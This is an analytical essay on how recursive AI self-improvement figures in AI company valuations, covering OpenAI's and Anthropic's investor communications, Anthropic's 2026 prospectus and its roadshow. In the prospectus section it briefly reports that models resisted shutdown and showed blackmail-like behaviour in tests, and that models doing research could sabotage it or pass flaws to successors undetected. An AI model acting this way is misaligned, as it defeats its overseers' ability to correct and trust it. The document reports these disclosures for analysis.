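A shortage of computing power may also limit self-improvement. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power. When it allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, it found almost no substitution. If that is right, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. But the result depends heavily on how far small experiments can stand in for large ones, which nobody knows.

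Tasks that only people can do could also hold back progress, as Amdahl's law suggests. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), whether an explosion occurs depends on the slower of two rates: how fast better software increases what the available compute can do, and how fast AI takes over the tasks that still need people.

### Evidence on the probability

Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues. They conclude that automation has not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but is probably getting close.

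Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI tests into one scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, so it could easily be wrong by enough to matter.

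It also leaves out research taste, the judgment a researcher uses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design and interpret experiments for a given problem. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran them and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for that task.

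The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the human experts' average cost. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that.

However, the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. A six-month lead therefore amounts to a factor of four on the first measure and about 1.3 on the second.

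There are also reasons to doubt that the result carries over to a frontier lab. The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rules on four of them, the two models they tested did roughly half as well, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models also rarely repeated an experiment to check that a gain was real, as the best human experts did. And among 540 final submissions from models, none contained a truly new idea. (Neither did the human ones, so the tasks may not have called for any.)

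Models' judgment looks less impressive on TASTE, a similarly named benchmark from Anthropic. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, and models do worse. But as a commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* pointed out, the researchers had discussed and adjusted their ratings, which the models had no chance to do. TasteVal is better evidence here because its scores are based on the results of experiments.

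Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, with parameters chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. This raised the chance that improving taste alone would make AI progress accelerate without limit from 51% to 88%, though they call the extrapolation naive. When they added taste to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustained itself across most of the plausible range for a lab that had automated everything. For a lab that still spent a third of its research budget on people, acceleration sustained itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Labs have recently looked more like this second case. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, and that OpenAI used 90% of its research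 compute for experiments in 2024.

On this evidence, a p of 5% looks low for a sharp technical acceleration at some point. Investors still have to consider whether it will happen before they need their money back, and the forecasts don't establish how much a shareholder would make from it.

### What should bring the figure down

A company can dominate a market and still leave most of the value with its customers, so treating s as a market share, as people often do, makes it far too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments that asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue, let alone their profit. If several labs reach the scenario at the same time and compete on price, s could be tiny. At 3%, the company in the example is worth $315 billion, hardly more than it would be without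 the scenario. Below 1.5%, the scenario makes the company worth less, because its owners would have earned more in the ordinary future.

Dilution, the shrinking of each existing stake as a company issues new shares, should lower the figure further. Selling shares at a fair price doesn't alone make existing owners poorer, since the company gets the cash. But a lab must buy an enormous amount of compute to reach the scenario, and whoever supplies that money will own part of the result. If the company sells a tenth of itself in each of four more rounds, today's owners keep 66%, and the $300 billion that the scenario contributed shrinks to $197 billion. Paying staff in shares also dilutes owners, without bringing in cash. Rolfes thought Anthropic's share-based pay might be between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter.

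A bigger risk is that a government nationalizes the company. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A government that believed this might take over the company, and it would probably pay something closer to the ordinary value than to 30% of $20 trillion. If there is a one in three chance that it does so and pays the ordinary value, the scenario adds $205 billion to the company's value instead of $300 billion.

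Heavy taxes are also more likely in a self-improvement scenario than in most other futures. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that redistribution on a huge scale is usually too wasteful to be worthwhile, but that in an explosive boom even very wasteful transfers would leave ordinary households much better off. In Chen's model, the prospect of such transfers lowers the price of AI shares today.

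Finally, an extra dollar may matter less in a very rich world, because people usually get less out of it as they become richer. If a dollar's value to someone is inversely proportional to their wealth, which is a common assumption, it is worth a tenth as much to a person who becomes ten times richer. On that assumption, an investor who expects to be ten times richer anyway should count the scenario's contribution as $30 billion instead of $300 billion.

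### AI shares as a hedge

The last argument assumes that the investor shares in the boom. Many people instead expect AI to take their jobs while the gains go to its owners. For them, an extra dollar would be worth more in the scenario than it is now, and AI shares would be a kind of insurance.

In April 2025, Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, first drafted a model of how a self-improvement scenario affects the value of AI companies. (AI agents wrote nearly all of the 2026 version from Chen's outline, as an experiment in automation.) In the model, a typical household can buy shares in listed companies but not founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity". In Chen's main example, this raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies'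 dividends grow faster than the economy just when the household most needs money, so it will pay extra for their shares in advance.

If the probability of a singularity is 0.5% a year, AI shares trade at 15.5 times their dividends and other shares at about 11. At 1% a year, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3, so investors pay about twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. They might pay this premium even if they dread the scenario and wish that nobody were working on it.

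Chen's model shows that such a motive could explain high prices for AI shares, but not that it does. The comparison with real markets is loose because it uses the technology-heavy Nasdaq index to represent AI shares, and that index could have risen simply because profits did. The insurance would also pay out only if a household owned the right companies and governments let it keep the gains.

### Why catastrophe hardly affects the price

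A real chance of disaster makes little difference to how attractive an AI company is to shareholders, because limited liability means they can lose no more than they paid for their shares, whatever harm the company does. If a company worth $300 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $300 billion between them, and the other $1.7 trillion would fall on everyone else.

Suppose that one in five self-improvement scenarios kills everyone, and the shares then pay nothing. In the illustrative example, the scenario's contribution falls from $300 billion to $240 billion, and the company's value falls from $585 billion to $525 billion. A 1% chance of human extinction therefore lowers the company's value by about a tenth. Chen's model gives a similar result. If the probability of a singularity is 1% a year, a one in five chance that the singularity causes extinction lowers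 the price of AI shares from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, and they still cost 1.7 times as much as other shares.

Investors care about staying alive, but a person who buys a few shares in a large company hardly changes the odds of a catastrophe and would die in one with or without the shares. Thiel's remark that nobody can collect on a bet that the world ends applies here too. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical list of risk factors for an AI company's share sale, the company regrets using the phrase "terminal value". The usual method of valuing a company does leave out the harm to everyone else. Some of the responsibility is much harder to avoid for an investor who funds a start-up's first round, because the company might not exist without that money.

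### What $965 billion requires

Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify the valuation its investors agreed to in May 2026. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and capital expenditure.

If investors want a 12% annual return and cash flow grows 3% a year forever, the standard formula values a company at its annual cash flow divided by the difference, 9%. Cash flow of $130 billion gives a value of about $1.4 trillion in 2030, or roughly $920 billion in 2026. Rolfes estimated that to produce that much cash, Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50%, which is the share of sales left after the direct cost of providing the service, mostly compute. It would also need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, and the low end of that range is about seven times its mid-2026 rate. Rolfes said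 that no software company had kept up such growth at this size.

This calculation has no separate term for a self-improvement scenario, so it can serve as a rough guide to Anthropic's ordinary value. In Rolfes's base case, that value was $550 billion to $875 billion. If the illustrative s and W are right, a p of 2% to 8% would make up the difference. The guide is only rough because the base case assumes revenue of $250 billion to $350 billion in 2030, which may already require AI to improve very quickly.

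A buyer who gave the scenario a 50% chance, closer to some of the forecasts, could justify the $965 billion valuation only by expecting the scenario to be worth much less to Anthropic's owners, about $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion instead of $6 trillion. A buyer who believed Rolfes's bull case, which valued the company at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, would have found the shares cheap even without considering AI that builds AI.

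## What OpenAI and Anthropic told their investors

An investor who pays extra for a self-improvement scenario may well have heard about it from the company selling the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have both talked publicly about AI that builds AI, but private companies mostly pitch to investors in private. Outsiders have to rely on press releases, remarks on stage, one leaked slide deck and, since October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus. In this material, self-improvement is a less common selling point than the companies' public talk would suggest. OpenAI hardly mentions it in its big fundraising announcements, and Anthropic did not plainly tell investors until November 2026 that self-improvement would help it beat competitors.

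### OpenAI's capped profit

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors while the original nonprofit stayed in control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement that OpenAI would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI expected this cap to be lower in later rounds.

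Someone who put in $10 million could therefore get back as much as $1 billion. Very few start-ups return that much, and critics on the forum Hacker News complained that a hundredfold limit was hardly a limit. Brockman replied that if OpenAI built AGI, it would create orders of magnitude more value than any existing company.

The cap was an odd way to attract investors. Suppose an investor saw a 2% chance that OpenAI would build AGI and that an uncapped stake would then be worth 1,000 times its cost. That chance would add 20 times the stake to the expected payoff without the cap, but only twice the stake with it. In that case, OpenAI was asking the investor to give up nine tenths of the value of the most extreme outcome, while leaving ordinary success untouched. But investors could also easily infer from the cap that OpenAI thought returns above a hundredfold were possible, since it would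 otherwise not need a rule for them.

Altman was more direct that May, when the journalist Connie Loizos asked him on stage how OpenAI would make money. He answered that it had never had any revenue and had no plans to get any. It had made a "soft promise" to investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to work out how to earn them a return. He told the audience that they could laugh, but that he really believed it. (The lack of a plan didn't last. Thirteen months later OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3.)

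So in 2019 the stated source of return was an extremely capable AI. Neither the announcement nor Altman's joke depended on that AI improving itself.

OpenAI later advised investors, in an operating agreement it quoted on its website, to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning about profit is a normal legal precaution, but the one about money is an argument against investing, because an enormous return is no use to somebody who can't spend it.

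Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had reportedly committed about $13 billion by 2023. Under their contract, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license covered only technology from before that point. On paper, OpenAI's largest investor had no right to use the technology in the scenario that was supposed to justify a hundredfold return. This suggests that Microsoft was paying for products it could sell in the meantime. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also privately defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors, a target that is easier to verify than AGI itself.

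### OpenAI's return to ordinary shares

Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would drop the cap. He wrote in a letter to staff that it "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies. In the valuation formula, he had lowered his estimate of s, the fraction of the scenario's value that would reach one company's shareholders. OpenAI completed the change in October, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft kept a stake of roughly 27%. Its rights to OpenAI's technology would last until 2032 and now included models built after AGI.

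Altman spoke more boldly about self-improvement over the same months. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this was different from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. He was describing AI that speeds up human researchers, which is the best supported of the three claims people make about AI building AI, but he gave it the name of a much bigger claim. He added that progress would look very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month.

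On the day OpenAI finished its restructuring, Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might totally fail. Anyone who bought the new shares could therefore know that OpenAI intended to automate its own research.

But OpenAI's announcements of its funding rounds were about things other than an intelligence explosion. In March 2025 it raised $40 billion, mostly from the Japanese group SoftBank, at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. The press release had AGI in its title, but the text described money for research, computing and better tools for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week. According to The Information, OpenAI was then forecasting revenue of $125 billion in 2029, with much of the growth from agents and new products. The forecast was ambitious but assumed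 a conventional business in which customers pay for software. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, expected something bigger. He had told his own shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about superintelligence, and he seems to have reached that view largely independently of OpenAI's public announcements.

In early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as the largest investors. Its announcements described a commercial loop in which more computing power allows better models and products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. This loop would work even if people did all of the AI research. One hint of a less conventional expectation appeared in the terms of Amazon's investment. Amazon held back $35 billion of its $50 billion until OpenAI met certain conditions, and The Information reported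 that these could include either a public offering or AGI.

OpenAI has since prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes its statement of June 8, 2026 that it had recently submitted a confidential prospectus, and that an offering might "be a while". In September the company published two pieces about self-improvement on the same day, one of them an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, or around $150,000 over a working year. Researchers evidently found the tools worth using when OpenAI was paying, but spending is poor evidence of how much the tools sped up research. Most of the increase came after late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just got access to the model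 later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's 2023 deck

Anthropic made a much stronger claim about competition much earlier. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the slides Anthropic was showing to investors, which described its plan to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. The company planned a model called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the most powerful AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

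If the claim was true, an investor who missed the round might never get another chance to back a winner. The claim also set a deadline of 2026, which a venture fund can act on.

TechCrunch's excerpts contain no explanation for the lead. It could come from self-improvement, because a lab whose AI does research would advance faster than a lab whose AI can't. It could also come from money, because the company with the best model gets the most customers, can afford the most computing power and so trains the best model again. The slides described Anthropic's goal as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which sounds like a reference to self-improvement, but TechCrunch connected the phrase to constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. A model trained this way is still far from being able to design its successor. The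 2023 pitch at most implied self-improvement, and an investor could have accepted all of it without expecting AI to improve itself.

The prediction looks doubtful so far. Chan and colleagues estimated that the best open models were only four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. A company that can slip within a quarter is not beyond its competitors' reach. The prediction holds up better if it meant that a small group of companies would stay ahead of all newcomers, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still lead. It also concerned the cycles after 2026, so it could still prove right.

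The slides caused more trouble among people who cared about AI safety. In a statement of its views published a month before the leak, Anthropic said that it kept some research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Many people concluded that Anthropic would stay near the frontier to study dangerous models but avoid pushing it forward. Some said its staff had told them this. Moskovitz, who had invested in the company's first, largely safety-motivated round, recalled hearing something similar from Amodei.

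The argument peaked in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and published benchmark scores above those of OpenAI's GPT-4. Critics on LessWrong felt that the company had told recruits and donors it would avoid taking the lead, while telling investors that competitors would be unable to catch up. Its defenders answered that nobody could cite a public promise to avoid the lead. The 2023 statement had also argued that useful safety research requires frontier models, and delaying one release did not commit the company to never taking the lead.

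The defenders seem to be right on the narrow question, because a private impression is not a commitment. But the slides are still very hard to reconcile with a wish not to advance capabilities, since they describe a plan to build a model ten times as capable as any that existed. Anthropic could in principle have trained Claude-Next and kept it for research, but it could not have automated large parts of the economy without selling it.

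### The essay of June 2026

*When AI builds itself*, which Favaro and Clark wrote for the public, contains the most detailed evidence that a frontier lab had published about its own use of AI in research. The lab published it while preparing to sell shares, but it doesn't promise a return.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.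 The company says the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and warns against expecting the same gain in real training.

These tests measure how well models carry out a task. To test judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then chose between the researcher's step and the model's. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. These results don't show that the models have better judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the company deliberately picked moments when the staff did badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time, a figure Anthropic reported in a footnote.

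The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, objected that the results show AI becoming a useful coding tool, and that general intelligence will require new ideas. This is a fair reading of most of the numbers, but the objection matters less to the self-improvement scenario than he suggests, because AI could speed up AI research a lot without being able to do everything a person can. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI is incremental anyway, and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

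They describe three futures. In the first, which they consider unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which they think is probably where Anthropic is heading, AI does most of the development while people still choose the direction. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which they call plausible. The second may be the most attractive to investors, because it could make an AI company enormously productive without the loss of control that would threaten everyone, including shareholders.

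### Conditional support for a pause

Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Anthropic's own offer to pause depended on other leading developers verifiably doing the same. Fortune (2026) described this more strongly, as Anthropic urging an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark also wrote that several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. They added that governments took decades to build the inspection systems behind arms treaties, and that whoever carried on in secret during a pause "could inherit the lead".

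That last point is close to the 2023 pitch, but is now presented as a warning. A lead valuable enough to make cheating on a pause worthwhile would also attract investors. Favaro and Clark added that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

The State of Brand, a marketing publication, called the offer the cheapest kind of safety pledge, because it binds Anthropic only after rivals slow down, under a verification system that doesn't exist. It is right about the cost, since the pledge gave shareholders no reason to expect lower profits. Critics can also point to Anthropic's earlier decision, in February 2026, to rewrite its safety policy and drop a promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. But a company that sincerely wanted a pause, and believed that stopping alone would achieve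 little, would make the same conditional offer, so the pledge is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives either way.

Within a week, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with safeguards that made it less useful to anyone trying to develop a frontier language model. The company said it added them because recent models could accelerate their own development. Users would not know when the safeguards were active, though Anthropic estimated that they would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that silently gave worse answers, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that a lab that wanted to slow self-improvement would stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had done the opposite. It may have believed that it was the safest company to be in the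 lead, but it had used a warning about self-improvement to justify hindering its competitors, which also serves its shareholders' interests.

### The charge that Anthropic timed the essay

Because the essay appeared three days after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, some critics assumed that the company had written it for investors. A Miami Herald report argued that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". It noted that Anthropic had also expanded access to its most powerful model a day after filing.

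The usual reply is that Anthropic has always talked like this, and plenty of evidence supports that. In 2023 Amodei signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The company's October 2024 safety policy required stricter safeguards for models that could automate AI research. In May 2026, a month before the essay, Clark gave Axios his forecast about models training their own successors. The May forecast is the weakest evidence, because a company that files in June has been preparing for months. The 2024 policy is much stronger evidence, because it deals specifically with self-improvement and predates the filing by about twenty months.

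Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it had always found it best to "socialize the concept" early. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the essay appeared that week.

Securities law gives a further reason to doubt that the essay was a sales document. A US company about to sell shares must avoid publicity that might increase demand before investors have seen a prospectus. Anthropic published its June 1 notice under a rule that permits only a few basic facts, and stated there that it was not offering to sell anything. Another rule lets a company keep releasing the kind of factual business information it regularly gives customers and others, as long as it doesn't aim the information at investors. Forecasts don't easily qualify for that exemption. Lawyers usually tell clients to say less during this period,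 so an essay full of predictions carried some legal risk, which Anthropic evidently found acceptable.

The record shows that Anthropic did not invent the warning to sell shares, but it does not rule out that someone timed the warning to help the sale.

### Why a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. A prospectus is part of a registration statement, which a company files before it sells new shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or was careless. Directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated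 with reasonable care.

A buyer who wins can recover the shares' loss in value, measured from no more than the offer price, minus any part that the defendants can show had another cause. Anthropic's offering eventually reached about $81 billion, so a 25% fall from the offer price would put up to about $20 billion at stake. Someone who loses money after trusting a company's blog post usually has a much harder case, because they have to rely on the general rule against securities fraud and prove that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

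The State of AI, a trade site, argues that for five years Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk and even benefited from doing so, because the subject set it apart from other labs. In a prospectus, the company can be held liable for what it says about that risk, and its readers are deciding whether to invest.

This liability makes a prospectus good evidence of what a company is prepared to defend in court, but it also encourages the company to list every risk its lawyers can think of. Buyers can sue over a danger the company left out, but they don't lose money because it warned of a disaster that never happened. Courts also tend not to hold a company liable for a forecast that turned out badly if specific warnings accompanied it. Warnings are even more useful in an initial public offering, because Congress excluded these offerings from a law that gives other companies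 extra protection for their forecasts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discourages generic risks and requires a summary when the list exceeds 15 pages.

In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages. In a list that long, a risk's inclusion shows very little about how likely the company considers it. Statements about things that have already happened are more informative, because a company can mislead investors by describing a known problem as merely possible. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had shown "behavior resembling blackmail".

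### Catastrophe in the risk factors

Anthropic wrote in the filing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" unless it was developed and operated with appropriate safeguards. The quoted phrase became the most cited in the filing, and some treated it as a confession. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that these risks needed more scrutiny before they became entangled with public markets.

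Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk briefly and in the passive voice to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He seems closer to the truth. Anthropic's statement that some people have concerns is much milder than Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan points out, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

The document's legal purpose explains another omission. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. A prospectus is meant to tell buyers how they could lose money, so harm to other people belongs in it only if it might cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Anthropic did warn that a catastrophic incident might be too large for any single insurer, and possibly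 for the whole insurance industry. Because shareholders have limited liability, most of such a loss would fall on people who never owned shares.

### Self-improvement in the prospectus

Anthropic discussed self-improvement among the risks it described to investors. It said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models.

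The blogger P.M. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage that goes further, in which Anthropic warned that a flaw in one Claude model could pass into the next and compound over successive versions, in ways that people might struggle to detect. Anthropic also warned that it might notice a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened. That is a fair description of the start of an intelligence explosion. In the filing, though, the immediate consequence is commercial, because such problems could stop the company from deploying the most advanced models.

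Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, goes much further, interpreting "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Carpenter, a much less sympathetic reader with no particular interest in AI, had a similar impression. He wrote that Anthropic spends much of the document assuring investors that fast recursive development is essential because of competitors and China.

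The passages that Nolan and Carpenter quote support the narrower claim that Anthropic already uses Claude to build Claude, expects to do more of this, and regards falling behind the frontier as a serious threat to its business. Mowshowitz's claim that self-improvement is the core of the plan is a judgment about emphasis. Anthropic's revenue came from customers paying for existing models, and it had grown very fast before anyone had fully automated AI development.

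The claim that Anthropic would lose without self-improvement also differs from the one in the 2023 slides, where the company told investors it could gain a lead that nobody could close. By 2026, if Mowshowitz is right, it was telling them that it had to automate research just to keep up. The later claim is less flattering, but investors may find it more persuasive because it gives a company a reason to spend heavily even if it doubts that anyone will win outright.

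### The roadshow

Anthropic made the clearest statement in November, during its roadshow, the series of presentations a company gives to investors before it sets the price of its shares. It also put a video of its pitch online, and Willison transcribed part of it. In the video Tom Brown, one of the founders, explains that Anthropic cares about "total effective compute", which is its physical computing capacity multiplied by the effect of every efficiency improvement it has found. He calls these improvements compute multipliers. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25.

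Multipliers compound, so two fourfold multipliers make a given set of chips 16 times as useful. A rival with four times as many chips but no multipliers would have only a quarter as much effective compute. Brown told investors that this gave Anthropic an advantage competitors would find hard to copy. He added that the company believed the process could accelerate "as we approach recursive self-improvement", with Claude eventually finding multipliers entirely by itself, faster and faster.

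Here Anthropic was using self-improvement to sell shares. Brown gave both the mechanism that the 2023 slides lacked and a reason why the lead might last. As an example of what AI could already do, he said that getting Claude to run on a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but when Anthropic began using AMD chips, its Mythos model did the job in three days with almost no human help. The example supports a large speed-up in engineering, but it doesn't show that Claude can discover multipliers unaided or that rivals won't find the same ones.

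The law also gives buyers some protection against false claims in a recorded roadshow, though the seller can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case about a registration statement, that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Brown said "We believe" when he made his prediction, so he took on much less legal risk with it than with his statement about the three days.

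Most of Anthropic's pitch was about parts of the business that could appeal to investors who didn't believe in recursive self-improvement. Brown's talk on compute was one of the video's 11 chapters. Three others featured customers from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. Other chapters covered products, strategy for business customers and the financial model. The headline figures on the offering's web page included quarterly revenue of $17 billion and more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. They also included a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency, the figure most closely related to Brown's argument.

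On November 18, the day before trading began, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company over Brown's argument. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors in private that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". The accusation is a little unfair in its details, because Brown was speaking in a public video and called the compute multipliers, not self-improvement, a competitive advantage. But he did tell investors that self-improvement would make the advantage grow, so Tegmark was right about the substance.

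### The result of the offering

Anthropic started its roadshow on November 10 with a goal of raising $64 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*. Demand was strong enough that it could ask for more. The final price of $83 a share was well above the previous range of $70 to $78, according to Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*. The company sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion in June.

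Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put the company's market value that evening at $1.75 trillion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than one and a half times its May valuation, so the public bought a little over 5% of it.

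The warnings didn't deter buyers. They may not have attracted any either, since investors had known Anthropic's views on the dangers for years, and in November they also had new sales figures to consider.

Amodei told CNBC that day that AI had become like a car that could suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. At the opening bell he said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Mowshowitz had found a weaker commitment in the prospectus, where Anthropic treats most forms of slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

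The new shareholders have little power over how fast Anthropic develops AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore slow development even if that reduced profits, and a shareholder who had bought because of Brown's multipliers would find it very hard to stop them.

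## Start-ups founded to build superintelligence

Anthropic's investors could judge the company by its sales as well as by the argument about self-improvement. Since 2024, investors have also put billions of dollars into companies with no revenue, no product and a few dozen employees. The valuations of these companies are weaker evidence of what investors expect from superintelligence than the lack of revenue and products might suggest, because investors also had several more ordinary reasons to buy shares.

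### How a company with no product gets a price

Investors in these start-ups are mostly paying for the founders. In Future Nexus' *AI's Pre-Product Gold Rush* (2025), David Roos, a partner at the venture firm Core Innovation Capital, said that money for companies building basic AI models seemed to go to a select few people with experience at top labs. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is an extreme case. In mid-2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It reportedly did not tell prospective investors what it was working on, and its pitch deck included no product or financial plan. The deal gave Murati one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined.

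If the research fails, a larger company may still buy one of these start-ups for its founders and staff. Meta had just put $14 billion into the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive, and had offered members of Murati's staff more than a billion dollars. Venture investors also usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back in a sale before the founders get anything. On those terms, investors who put $2 billion into a company at a $12 billion valuation can recover all of it if the company sells for $2 billion, so they don't have to be confident that it is worth $12 billion.

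The upper limit on the possible gains is also unusually hard to estimate. Investors can value a new bank using decades of data on how large banks get. No such data exist for a company that owns a superintelligence, so even a small chance of becoming one can justify almost any price.

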